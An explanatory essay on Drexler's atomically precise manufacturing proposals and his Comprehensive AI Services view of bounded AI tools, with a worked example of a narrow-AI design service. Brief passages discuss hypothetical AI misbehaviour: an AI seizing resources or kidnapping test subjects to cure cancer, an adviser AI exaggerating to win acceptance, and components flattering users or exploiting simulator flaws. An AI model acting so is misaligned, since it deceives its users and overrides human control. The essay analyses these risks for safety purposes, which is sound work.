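# Atomically Precise Manufacturing Through Narrow AI Tools and Step-by-Step Engineering

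## What are atomically precise manufacturing and productive nanosystems?

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed technology for making products, including large ones, whose atoms are bonded in a specified arrangement. Nanoscale machines would build these products by guiding chemical reactions. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined the idea in a 1981 scientific paper, popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked through its physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He first called it "nanotechnology", but after people began using that word for much other research, he switched to "molecular manufacturing", which means roughly the same as APM.

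Drexler has since turned to artificial intelligence, arguing that advanced AI can be a set of bounded services rather than one autonomous agent. Together with his earlier work on APM, this suggests a route to APM in which people direct an engineering program step by step and AI tools solve its well-specified design problems. An obvious objection is that joining the parts and steering the research would require an autonomous agent after all. Judging that objection requires some idea of what the program would have to build.

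### Chemistry guided by machines

In an ordinary reaction vessel, dissolved molecules collide at random. Chemists steer the outcome indirectly, by choosing reactants that form the desired bond more readily than any other. In mechanically guided chemistry, or mechanosynthesis, a machine would hold reactive molecules in place so that they bond only at the intended site.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange of letters in which Drexler explains how this process differs from chemistry in solution. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than solvent and random motion, bring molecules together, and position alone determines where the bond forms. Keeping other molecules apart prevents most side reactions. Correctly aligned molecules also vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, which gives them many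 chances to react and has a catalyst-like effect. For suitably chosen reactants, Drexler expects one device to perform around a million reliable steps per second.

One of his proposed reactions adds carbon to a workpiece in three movements. The machine pushes a carbon-rich fragment with a highly reactive end into a strained double bond, where it inserts without an energy barrier. The machine then twists the tool 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds to the carbon, and pulls the tool away to break the other, leaving the carbon on the workpiece.

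In Drexler's example, the machine controls only the motion of the molecules. The carbon is never loose, because atoms stay bonded to their neighbours as the molecules come together. Popular accounts often wrongly describe tiny fingers that pick up single atoms and set them down. Positioning the molecules requires a precision of about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a carbon bond, according to Drexler's *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. The machine would be far larger than the molecules it holds. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a Drexler design for a positioning arm 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, with 49 parts besides its base.

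Drexler's dispute with Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, began with the picture of fingers. Smalley argued that such fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place atoms. Drexler replied that his proposals contain no fingers. Smalley answered that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme, that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce silicon crystals or steel. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, interviewed specialists for its June 2015 review, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, and none of them suggested that the exchange had settled whether APM is feasible.

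### From molecules to large objects

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A single device adding a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to place them all, so any practical system needs enormous numbers of devices working at once.

Smaller parts can repeat their motions more often because they travel shorter distances. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), notes from the grant-maker's investigation of APM, Drexler imagines molecules moving past a device at 10 centimetres per second, one nanometre apart, which gives 100 million reactions per second. According to GiveWell's quotation from the same conversation, he then divides this rate by 100 to allow for the rest of the system, and still concludes that a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another in roughly 1,000 seconds, given enough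 energy and cooling.

The smallest devices would pass their output to larger devices, which would join it into larger pieces. Lewis (2009), surveying the field, describes a design by the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix in which each fabricator makes a block 200 nanometres wide from some 8,000 parts of about 176,000 atoms each. A solid block of that size holds about 1.4 billion atoms, so a device placing a million atoms a second could build it in under half an hour. A module with a few thousand fabricators combines their blocks into pieces a few micrometres across. Larger manipulators then join those pieces in more than a dozen stages, until the product is big enough to pick up. Because the fabricators work in parallel, making a bigger product takes more devices but not much more time.

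A later design by John Burch and Drexler replaces most of these stages with a thin sheet of fabricators. Raw material enters on one side, and the product grows on the other, one layer at a time. Neither design calls for a machine that can make anything. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that efficient devices would each need to specialise in particular input molecules, and that a factory would combine many kinds of device to make a range of products. All of these figures come from calculations. Phoenix's design also starts with a working fabricator and does not cover how to make the first one.

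### The ribosome

A productive nanosystem is a system of nanoscale machines that follows a program to make other atomically precise structures. Every living cell contains examples, such as ribosomes. A ribosome moves along a strand of messenger RNA, a working copy of a gene, in which each group of three letters specifies one amino acid. A carrier molecule brings that amino acid into position, and the ribosome joins it to the end of a growing chain. The finished chain folds into a protein, and different strands produce different proteins.

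The bacterial ribosome consists of about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules. According to the US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), these parts will assemble into a ribosome in a test tube under the right conditions, and other ribosomes make the proteins. Productive nanosystems therefore already make parts for other productive nanosystems. Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a technology roadmap that Drexler helped to lead, notes that natural productive nanosystems make billions of tons of material a year at low cost.

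This shows that nanoscale machines can carry out programmed, atomically precise synthesis, but it leaves the harder parts of the APM proposal unproven. A ribosome joins its building blocks into a linear chain that folds itself in water, producing a soft material that survives only within a narrow range of temperatures and surroundings. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, says that living things have intricate structures made of weak materials, while industry shapes diamond, silicon and metals far more coarsely than atom by atom. Mature APM would have to build intricate structures from strong materials, with bonds running in three dimensions and machinery that works without a solvent, and no organism does this.

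The tonnage that organisms produce is also weaker evidence for large-scale APM than it looks, because they reach it through cells that grow and divide, each with its own ribosomes. Organisms do not pass parts from arrays of small machines to larger machines that assemble a hard product from a data file. Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield who spoke to GiveWell, accepts organisms as proof that nanoscale machines can convert energy, process information and perform chemical synthesis. But he doubts that APM could outdo organisms at their own tasks, or that soft, protein-like systems would lead to hard ones, as Drexler proposes.

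### Neighbouring technologies

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research program, defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This definition covers much successful work that is not APM.

Nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes get their useful properties from their small dimensions. Manufacturers produce them with bulk processes, which usually control the size of a structure but not the position of each atom.

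DNA origami comes closer. Researchers choose DNA strands that fold together into a planned shape, which can contain millions of atoms in known positions. The strands find one another by random motion, without a machine to guide them. The National Research Council committee explained that this limits complexity because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fatal one rises with the number of parts. If each joint had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and any failure ruined the product, about 37 percent of objects with 1,000 joints would come out right, compared with about one in 22,000 objects with 10,000 joints.

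Scanning-probe microscopes, which pass a very sharp tip over a surface, can move single atoms. In 1990, IBM researchers reported using one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero. Those atoms were only weakly bound. Later groups worked with stronger bonds, removing chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and placing single phosphorus atoms in the crystal. These results show that atomic precision is possible in hard materials, but the microscope is a large laboratory machine that works on a few sites at a time.

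Battelle Memorial Institute and Foresight Nanotech Institute define APM more broadly, as any controlled sequence of operations that builds with atomic precision, and they class scanning-probe devices as prototypes. Lewis adds that these prototypes are not productive nanosystems because they are neither nanoscale nor atomically precise themselves.

As of late 2026, no one has built an APM system in the sense of nanoscale machines that make large products. Rintamaki (2024), a supporter of the idea, judged in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* that the book's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, but still found only a handful of relevant published experiments and no motor built by mechanosynthesis.

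### The 2006 National Research Council review

The fullest official assessment of feasibility began when Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. The Council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and decided to also consider the broader question of whether manufacturing systems could build complex, many-part products with molecular precision. It concluded that self-assembly could make products of moderate complexity.

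The National Research Council committee distinguished what theorists can calculate from what anyone can predict. Theorists can model tools and components that nobody can yet build, test on a computer whether a structure would be stable, and calculate in theory how perfect and complex the products might be. The committee granted that the technical arguments, chiefly those in *Nanosystems*, "make use of accepted scientific knowledge".

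The committee said that the performance of real systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", including the range of reactions they could carry out, their error rates, their speed and their energy efficiency. Practicality depends on these quantities, since the committee thought that making large objects this way would take very few errors, very high speed and near-perfect efficiency. It also could not predict the best line of research toward systems that far surpass biology. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket spaceflight, which has since become routine engineering, and to present-day studies of space elevators, which have not been built.

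The committee advised funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations that link to the abstract models and guide the long-term vision. It suggested looking for directions that biochemists were not already pursuing, choosing some basic experiments critical to the long-term goals, and planning proof-of-principle studies with immediate value. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes the committee's reason, which is that experiments would supply "ground truth" for the models.

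Drexler's blog post *Molecular Manufacturing* (2010) gives a more positive summary. By his account, the committee found that his analysis rests on accepted science and addresses the major technical questions. It also held that only experiments could answer the critical questions and that such research deserves support. He concedes that the tone is skeptical, but reads the reservations as a list of work not yet done rather than as errors in his analysis. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he calls the recommendations "favorable".

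Much of this is fair. The committee named no specific mistake in his calculations, and it recommended research. But it never said that the analysis deals adequately with the major questions, only that arguments on speed, errors and efficiency exist. The excerpts in *Molecular Manufacturing* also stop one sentence before the committee's remark that these arguments "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan". GiveWell called the review inconclusive on feasibility, which is the better reading, because the committee favoured experiments but left open whether APM would work as Drexler describes.

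### Tools, services and agents

Drexler's more recent work concerns the risks of AI. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *Eric Drexler* calls his approach to these risks Comprehensive AI Services. The approach depends on a distinction between kinds of AI system that people tend to confuse in everyday speech.

An AI tool is software that a person applies to one step of a job. For example, a chemist gives a program a protein's sequence, gets a predicted shape, and decides what to do with it.

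An AI service performs a type of task on request. Its description states what it does but doesn't specify how its makers built it. A chemist might ask a design service for a protein that binds two specific molecules and bends between them, and set a limit on computing time. The service may run several tools and discard thousands of candidates along the way. The task is still bounded because it has a fixed scope and computing limit, and it ends when the service delivers an answer.

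An agent pursues a goal in the world by choosing its own intermediate steps over time. An agent whose goal is a working molecular motor might pick the designs to try, order the DNA, book the laboratory, study the results, switch approaches, and continue for months.

Agency comes in degrees. A service given a vague request and a very large budget acts more like an agent, while requiring a person's approval before every experiment makes an agent more like a service. The same underlying model can fill any of the three roles, depending on who sets the goal, who picks the next step and what ends the work.

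## What does Drexler claim about AI and the road to nanotechnology?

Drexler has written a great deal about molecular machines and AI, but he does not seem to have argued in any single text that people could reach APM by directing a program of bounded AI tools. To test that idea, readers have to assemble it from two technical reports, a later reassessment and a series of essays, several of which hardly mention nanotechnology. The parts fit together well, though some of the links between them are inference and not Drexler's own claims.

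### Two lines of work

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) dates his concern about AI to around 1977, when he began studying advanced molecular technologies. In about 1990, he and Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, discussed how to manage untrustworthy AI systems. Minsky suggested that he write the ideas up, and he did so 25 years later.

By then Drexler was working on both AI and APM. In January 2015, three months before the AI report appeared, he was discussing the feasibility of APM with Open Philanthropy. The report mentions molecular technology only in a historical note, but in his online biography, *About the Author*, Drexler traces the systems-level approach of his AI research back to his molecular engineering.

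In a talk called *Reframing Superintelligence*, a title he reused for a later report, Drexler (2018) said that people had once been willing to discuss nanotechnology but not advanced AI, and that the reverse was now true. He also said that AI could expand what the world can produce through "physics-limited production technology", a phrase that fits APM, but that people were not yet prepared to discuss this. That may be why he writes so little about nanotechnology when his subject is AI, although he does not give this as the reason.

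### The 2015 report: distilling AI into specialists

The report starts from an emergency in which AI systems can build better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, and nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any person. People will use the systems anyway because they are too valuable to leave alone. Drexler asks what developers could safely do with them in the meantime.

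Drexler's answer is to make an AI smaller instead of smarter. He imagines an operation, *Improve*, that takes an AI to do the work, an AI for it to rewrite, and a measure of success, and produces a new AI. If the measure is intelligence, repeating the operation could lead to runaway improvement. If the measure is brevity, and the result must still be able to learn a broad set of tasks, the operation produces the shortest general learner that the first AI can write. Drexler calls this distillation, and the "MDL" in his title stands for minimum description length, his measure of brevity. Distillation should remove vocabulary, history and the facts of chemistry, because they take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later. The result would resemble an infant that can learn any language but hasn't learned one yet.

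Developers would then teach each copy a different subject and combine these specialists into larger systems, such as an engineering service. In this early version of the bounded task, the specialists work on the problems people give them, use only the computing resources people assign, and finish by delivering an answer. Drexler contrasts this with a dangerous path, in which a single system improves itself without guidance, acquires broad knowledge of the world, forms long-range goals and acts on plans of global scope.

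Drexler does not claim that distillation makes AI safe. People could combine harmless specialists into a system with dangerous abilities, and he accepts that planning ranges continuously from circuit design to grand strategy. His examples of specialists include theorem provers and designers of hypersonic aircraft. Extending the scheme to molecular machines is a small inference, since designing them is also engineering.

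### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) asks whether general AI needs to be an agent. He proposes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general ability belongs to a growing collection of services and no single service has all of it. Many researchers had assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an agent, a single system that learns, plans, acts and rewrites itself to become more capable.

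Drexler's argument begins with AI research and development, which consists of separate tasks such as designing a network, preparing training data and testing the result. If AI can eventually take over human tasks, it can take over these too, one at a time. Progress then speeds up without any system rewriting itself.

If a client needs something that no existing service offers, services that develop other services can interpret the request, then design, train, test and deliver a new system. The collection can therefore come to cover any task, although each service covers only a few. In his 2018 talk, Drexler said that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) fills the role of "general" in AGI.

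Drexler often uses translation as an example. A translation service takes text in one language and returns it in another. A chemist's knowledge might help it translate a chemistry book, but its task would still end when it returned the text. Gathering resources or protecting itself would not help it translate. CAIS also includes agents as products. A self-driving car, for example, plans and acts, but its task ends at the destination. Drexler presents CAIS both as a description of how developers already build AI and as advice to keep building it that way.

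The 2019 report also describes AI services for engineering design. Some would turn a request into a technical specification, and others would generate and test candidate designs. Drexler treats human oversight as part of design work, because a design is only good if it gives people what they want. He says AI may have to steer a missile or make a fast financial trade because people are too slow. Choosing a strategy takes longer, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. He expects senior decision-makers to keep making those choices themselves.

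Drexler's discussion of biomedical research comes closest to describing something like an APM program. He responds to a scenario from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people as test subjects. Drexler argues that curing cancer involves many tasks. Scientists develop techniques, run experiments and model biological systems, managers allocate money, and physicians and regulators have their own roles. Different AI systems could take on different activities, and none of them would need a definition of human welfare. He adds that this would still be true with radically better physical tools, perhaps from "molecular systems engineering".

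In that passage, nanotechnology is a tool for medicine, not the goal of the research. The same reasoning could apply to a program whose goal is APM, but law and medical ethics already require human oversight of experiments on patients. A laboratory building molecular machines would face fewer such requirements, so its managers would need other reasons to keep people in charge.

### After large language models

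By 2023, large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had become the centre of AI development. Drexler thought CAIS still described AI well in the abstract, but he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and now a single model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He argued that this breadth made specialisation easier, because developers could fit one model to many roles with extra training or a suitable prompt. He also began to describe how people could organise such roles into what he called open agencies.

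But Drexler accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had reduced their value. In 2019 he had argued that packing every ability into one agent would add needless complexity. He conceded that the new models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively, because they already held a wide range of abilities in one system. His case for services now had to depend more on safety and on the claim that a unified agent offers little extra value.

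### The 2024 article

*AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* connects AI to Drexler's 1981 plan, which was to design proteins that would serve as molecular machinery and use that machinery to build structures to complex atomic specifications. Protein design proved possible but very hard, and by his account progress was disappointing for 40 years. Drexler writes that this obstacle has "melted away" with the arrival of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and generative models that propose new ones.

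Drexler still expects a long chain of work, from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. The combined position depends on his claim about the later stages: "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace." Design was the bottleneck in the first stage until AI sped it up, and Drexler expects this pattern to repeat. He offers no separate argument for the later stages, so he is extending one case to several others that involve different materials and machines.

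Drexler opens the article by saying that the prospects for advanced nanotechnology "can largely be set aside" for present purposes. In the first version, e-mailed to subscribers on 31 March 2024 as *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, he went further and told readers they could ignore these prospects for most practical purposes. His reason is that robotics, greater production capacity and automated research point in the same direction, with broadly similar implications. He calls AI "pivotal" and physical technologies "secondary".

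Drexler still holds to the technical claim. In the same article, he forecasts that advanced nanotechnology could cut the mass and cost of space vehicles by a factor of ten or more and help restore the atmosphere within decades. But his case about AI does not depend on nanotechnology, and he has not made a nanotechnology program one of his main recommendations. He describes AI as helping people to design and deploy complex systems, but does not discuss who would run the long chain of work or whether agents would take part.

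### A hypercapable world

Other essays in the same series, *AI Prospects*, fill some of that gap. In *The Platform*, Drexler divides a large project into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, which overlap in practice. Design starts with vague aims, which people refine into specifications in conversation with AI systems, and generative models propose alternatives. He argues that even drafting a plan that would span decades and use vast resources is a bounded task. The model delivers the plan, then people compare it with others and discard most of them.

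*Framework for a Hypercapable World* draws Drexler's series together after two years and 27 articles. Drexler explains that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, identified and summarised the core ideas while he steered the drafts and edited the result, so the wording is only partly his. A hypercapable world is one in which AI has greatly expanded people's capacity to design, build and deploy complex systems. Drexler describes intelligence as a resource that people can apply to this work, and denies that it has to be a creature with its own purposes.

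Drexler uses the large organisation as his model for directing the work. Planning teams propose alternatives, leaders choose among them, other units carry out jobs with fixed scopes and budgets, and monitors report problems so that the leaders can revise the plan. People have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, although no one person understood the whole project. AI systems could compete to write plans, criticise one another's proposals and carry out the bounded jobs, while people advised by AI make the choices.

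The Moon landings show that an organisation can direct work that no member fully understands. They are weaker evidence about AI tools, because the engineers who made the parts fit together were agents with broad knowledge of the world. Drexler mentions APM only in the essay's notes, where he calls it a longer-term prospect that is physically realistic but "outside current credibility".

### The position in five premises

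Together these texts support a position with five premises:

1. Design is the main bottleneck on the road to APM.
2. The design work divides into well-specified subtasks.
3. Bounded AI tools can solve those subtasks.
4. People, helped by such tools, can integrate the results and direct the research.
5. People will have reason to keep the work organised this way.

Drexler states the first premise almost word for word in the 2024 article. He argues for the second and third for engineering in general, and protein design is a molecular example of the third. But the second premise requires more than he does. In the 2019 report, he argues that an AI system can stay focused on a task that nobody has formally specified, such as translation. Molecular design probably needs tighter specifications, because a program may have to score thousands of candidates without a person looking at each one.

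The fourth premise comes from Drexler's writing on engineering design, medical research and large projects. The fifth comes from his arguments that unified agents add little value and that decision-makers will want to keep their authority. Applying these ideas to nanotechnology is an inference, and so is combining all five premises into a single argument.

If experiments hold the field back more than design does, the first premise fails and better design tools will speed up progress less than Drexler expects. If the work does not divide neatly, or bounded tools cannot do the pieces, the program will need AI with a broader scope. The fourth premise is open to the objection that integration and research direction require an agent. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that people could reach APM this way, and the fifth gives a reason to think they would.

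### The lone inventor and the factory

In the usual alternative, AI does the whole job. In the classic version, one superintelligent agent works out the science, designs the machines and arranges for someone to build them. More recent versions have many agents. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that a vast population of superhuman agents would probably invent technologies on the level of molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

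Drexler does not dispute that AI could design molecular machines better than any person. He disagrees about who sets the goal, chooses the next line of work and decides when to stop. In a program built on AI services, people make those choices, and a service that has designed a motor does not then pursue uses for it.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo points out that Drexler had earlier come to promote nanotechnology as atomically precise manufacturing, in contrast to self-replicating nanomachines. Ngo sees a clear parallel with the contrast between Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) and a superintelligence that improves itself. He wrote the piece after several conversations with Drexler and revised its summary of CAIS in response to Drexler's comments.

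In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described molecular assemblers that could copy themselves, and warned of what might happen if the copying ran out of control. Many people still associate nanotechnology with that image. His later designs use a factory of specialised devices, which Rintamaki likens to a super-fast 3D printer. One factory could make the parts for another, but no device inside a factory could copy itself. CAIS similarly replaces the self-improving agent with a whole system of research and development, in which AI still helps to build better AI.

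The comparison is more useful for understanding Drexler than for predicting what will happen to AI. A device from a nanofactory lacks nearly everything it would need to survive and reproduce outside, so turning it into a replicator would take a great deal of new engineering. Turning a general language model into an agent takes much less, and Drexler accepted in 2023 that a prompt can be enough to make a model play the part of an AI pursuing goals.

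Ngo also doubts that CAIS could compete with a unified agent, because he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into a competitive system. But he finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI.

### What Drexler does not claim

Drexler claims that people do not need a self-directed AGI to get the benefits of advanced AI, and that AI services available before one is built could help defend against it. In the 2019 report, he says someone will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it, and he expects advanced services to make building it easier. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

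Drexler also sees risks in AI services, which could strengthen people with bad intentions and speed up the development of seductive products that harm their users. Services might also interact in ways that produce agent-like behaviour, a problem he says needs further study.

Drexler's idea of human direction leaves people with fairly little of the work. He thinks AI could eventually automate the full range of technical and managerial tasks in biomedical research, while people still set aims and choose among major options. A program could count as human-directed in his sense even if AI systems designed every part and ran nearly every experiment.

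He also avoids giving dates in his recent essays. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he asks what would have to happen for things to go well, and leaves forecasting to others: "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options." A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* cites an evaluation of 30-year predictions that seven futurists made in 1995. Drexler, who expected complete molecular assemblers by 2026, came last. His record is a strong reason to doubt any timetable he might offer, but a much weaker reason to doubt his account of how people could organise the work.

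The commenter was responding to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt thinks Drexler wants his recent essays to show readers the range of systems that people could build, so that they can make better choices. This is a more modest aim than that of the 2019 report, in which Drexler openly recommended the services model. Cotton-Barratt describes the recent essays as not quite prediction and not quite prescription. He also lists questions on which he thinks Drexler has written too little. One, which bears directly on the fifth premise, is what happens in situations where people would want agents, even in a world with many powerful AI systems that are not agents.

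## How would a design system made of narrow AI specialists work?

Drexler sketched an engineering service made of narrow AI specialists in the appendix to his 2015 report and again in a chapter on design and planning in the 2019 report. Both sketches cover engineering in general, and neither uses molecular machines as its example, but they are still his most detailed account of how design work could be divided into bounded tasks.

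Drexler chose engineering partly because people already divide the work up. A firm breaks the requirements for a whole product into requirements for its subsystems, then into jobs for specialists in structures, electronics or optics. Tasks and proposed solutions pass back and forth between the levels. He adds that a single all-purpose AI would have to do the same jobs internally.

### The parts and what passes between them

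In the 2015 report, Drexler suggests that any or all of the specialists could start each task from the same fixed state. If all of them did, they would exchange and keep the following:

| Part | Receives | Returns | Keeps after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation interface | The user's words and sketches | Annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria | Language and preference settings |
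| Specification generator | Those diagrams and tables | A formal, physical description of the task | Nothing |
| Design generator | The specification, past designs and earlier scores | Candidate designs | Nothing |
| Simulation server | A candidate and its test conditions | Predicted physical behaviour | Nothing |
| Evaluator | The specification, a candidate and simulation results | A score | Nothing |
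| Curator and catalogue | Designs that scored well | Past designs that match a search | Designs that are new and good enough |
| Explainer | Physical descriptions of tasks and designs | Versions that the interface can present | Nothing |

The user deals only with the conversation interface, which handles the vocabulary of one branch of engineering. Behind it, the specification generator flags any requirement that is ambiguous, inconsistent with the others or impossible to satisfy, and the explainer turns the problem into a question for the user. This exchange may repeat several times before design work begins. Separate specialists then do all the engineering, working from the formal description.

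In the 2019 version, the interface uses more information about people. Drexler wants it to draw on models of what they approve and disapprove of, so that it includes standard features by default and drops options with predictable bad side effects.

Both designs are built around a generate-and-test loop. The generator proposes a candidate, the evaluator scores it using simulations, and the score guides the next proposal. The system can succeed with a poor generator, even if 999 in 1,000 candidates are useless, as long as computing is cheap enough to test them all and the evaluator identifies the good one. A poor evaluator does far more damage, because the bad designs it scores highly get through.

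The system accumulates engineering experience only in the catalogue. The curator stores each design in a short, general form with adjustable dimensions, which makes it easier to find and reuse. Drexler compares the catalogue to a growing set of provisional if-then rules. He also likes the fixed starting state because software that behaves the same way every time is easier to debug. Another advantage of a catalogue over a network that keeps learning is that people can read and delete its entries.

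A real system would divide the work more finely. Circuits, airframes and chemical syntheses each need different design methods, and deciding how to combine subsystems needs others. In *The Platform*, Drexler still expects generative design for complex systems to need many components in different roles.

When a design passes, the explainer describes it in terms the user can follow. A system that explains its own proposals might also learn to persuade users to accept them, a problem Drexler addresses in his 2019 discussion of AI advice. If developers train an adviser on the results of its advice, its expected score is roughly the chance that the client accepts a proposal multiplied by the value of the outcome, so it can raise its score by exaggerating. If developers instead score a proposal by how well it would turn out if the client accepted it, persuasion no longer raises the score. The adviser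 can then offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour persuasive systems, since developers succeed by attracting users.

### Why no part optimises the world or itself

Drexler admits that his design service resembles the classic picture of a dangerous AI, because it can model the outside world, make plans and talk to people. But he argues that each part has a limited task. The generator's task ends when it produces a candidate design, and the evaluator's ends when it scores one. Neither needs a utility function over states of the world (a rule that ranks every way the world could be), because the specification ranks only designs.

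No part of the system has the task of improving itself, either. As elsewhere in CAIS, separate development services upgrade the specialists, using experience from finished products. A generator might produce better designs with ten times the computing power, but acquiring that power isn't part of its task.

Drexler also expects selection to keep components to their tasks. Developers favour components that work well at low cost, and anything a component does beyond its task uses up resources, so strong optimisation should remove it. This is a good argument about wasteful behaviour, but the same selection would reward behaviour that raises the score, such as flattering the user or exploiting a flaw in a simulation.

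### An arm that must hit one site

Suppose a chemist wants an arm that places a reactive molecule on one site of a surface and not on the site next to it. The chemist first asks for an arm that never misses. The specification generator flags this as impossible, because heat keeps the arm moving and there is always a small chance that it swings far enough to miss. The chemist settles for one miss in 100 million placements at 300 K (27 °C) and allows the system to simulate up to 10,000 candidates.

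This example assumes that the neighbouring site is 0.25 nanometres away, which is of the right order for atoms on a surface. If the molecule bonds to the nearer site, an error of more than 0.125 nanometres towards the neighbour makes it bond to the wrong one.

How far the tip strays depends on its stiffness, *s*, which is the force needed to move it by a given distance. At temperature *T*, heat gives the tip's springlike motion in each direction an average stored energy of ½*kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A spring that moves a distance *x* stores ½*sx*². Setting the two equal gives the typical error, σ:

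σ = √(*kT*/*s*)

Robert Freitas uses the same relation in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. The relation leaves out quantum effects, which Rintamaki agrees are minor at room temperature for parts at least a nanometre across.

The generator starts with a slender arm. In simulation, a sideways push of 0.1 nanonewtons moves its tip by 0.1 nanometres, so its stiffness is 1 newton per metre (N/m). The evaluator calculates a typical error of 0.064 nanometres, so the wrong site is only 1.9 standard deviations away. The arm fails because thermal errors follow a bell curve, and about 2.6 percent of them would move the tip at least that far towards the wrong site.

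The generator next proposes a thicker arm. The stiffness of a simple rod fixed at one end rises with the fourth power of its width, so a rod of the same length has to be only 78 percent wider to be ten times as stiff. At 10 N/m, the typical error falls by a factor of about three, to 0.020 nanometres, which puts the wrong site 6.1 standard deviations away. The failure rate falls by a factor of about 64 million, to about 4 in 10 billion, and the arm passes.

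The curator stores the second arm with its width and length as adjustable values, along with the test conditions. Suppose another user later wants no more than one miss in 10¹⁵ placements. The catalogue supplies the stored arm, and the evaluator finds that it misses about 400,000 times too often. The generator can start from this arm and make it another 14 percent wider, which would give it the required stiffness of about 17 N/m.

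Both error-rate thresholds come from Drexler's work. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he would accept an error rate as high as one in 10⁸ in a minimal assembler of about 20 million atoms, but expected one in 10¹⁵ from more mature systems. At one operation per atom, the looser threshold allows an average of one mistake per five assemblers.

Drexler, in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, estimates that careful design can typically give a stiffness above 20 N/m, which limits the typical error to about 0.014 nanometres. By that estimate, an arm this stiff could meet even the stricter request, but no one has built one to check.

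The explainer could convert these error rates into misses over time. Drexler expects one device to make a million placements a second. At that rate, the slender arm would miss 26,000 times a second and the thicker one about once every 41 minutes. The chemist might tighten the pass mark after seeing that it would allow a miss every 100 seconds.

### The numbers that came from outside

The generator chose the shape of the arm, and the simulation supplied its stiffness. The verdict also depended on numbers that neither tool chose:

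- The temperature was 300 K. At 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen, the slender arm would miss about 6 times in 100,000.
- The miss distance was 0.125 nanometres, which came from the spacing of the sites and the rule that the nearer site wins. Drexler gives 0.15 nanometres as a typical tolerance. With that figure, the 10 N/m arm would miss almost 5,000 times less often.
- There was one neighbouring site. A second one on the opposite side would double the failure rate.
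- The pass mark was one miss in 100 million.
- The search could try at most 10,000 candidates.
- The rate of a million placements a second turned a failure rate into a time between misses.
- The curator needed thresholds for how new and how good a design must be before it enters the catalogue.
- The simulator contained numbers for the strength and length of each type of bond, which its developers had chosen.

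Boltzmann's constant also came from outside the tools, but no one on the project could have picked a different value.

If the chemist leaves one of these numbers open, the generator can set it to a value the chemist doesn't want. Without a fixed temperature, for example, the easiest solution might be to cool the whole factory to 77 K, where an arm with a stiffness of little more than 2 N/m would pass.

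AI tools could help with much of the list. One service could look up the site spacing, and another could estimate how many misses a product can have and still work. The pass mark is harder to delegate because it depends on what the product is for. In a block of 1.4 billion atoms, like those in Phoenix's factory design, four misses in 10 billion would leave at least one atom out of place in about 43 percent of blocks. That might not matter in a structural block, but it might make a computer part fail.

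### Where a simulated score can mislead

The evaluator tests arms only in a simulator, which moves atoms according to a formula for the energy of each arrangement. A full quantum calculation would take far too long for an arm with millions of atoms, so the formula is usually a force field, which treats bonds roughly as springs and sorts atoms into a limited number of types.

Conventional force fields can differ from quantum calculations by well over 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard of chemical accuracy. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five, and an error of 5 changes it by a factor of more than 4,000.

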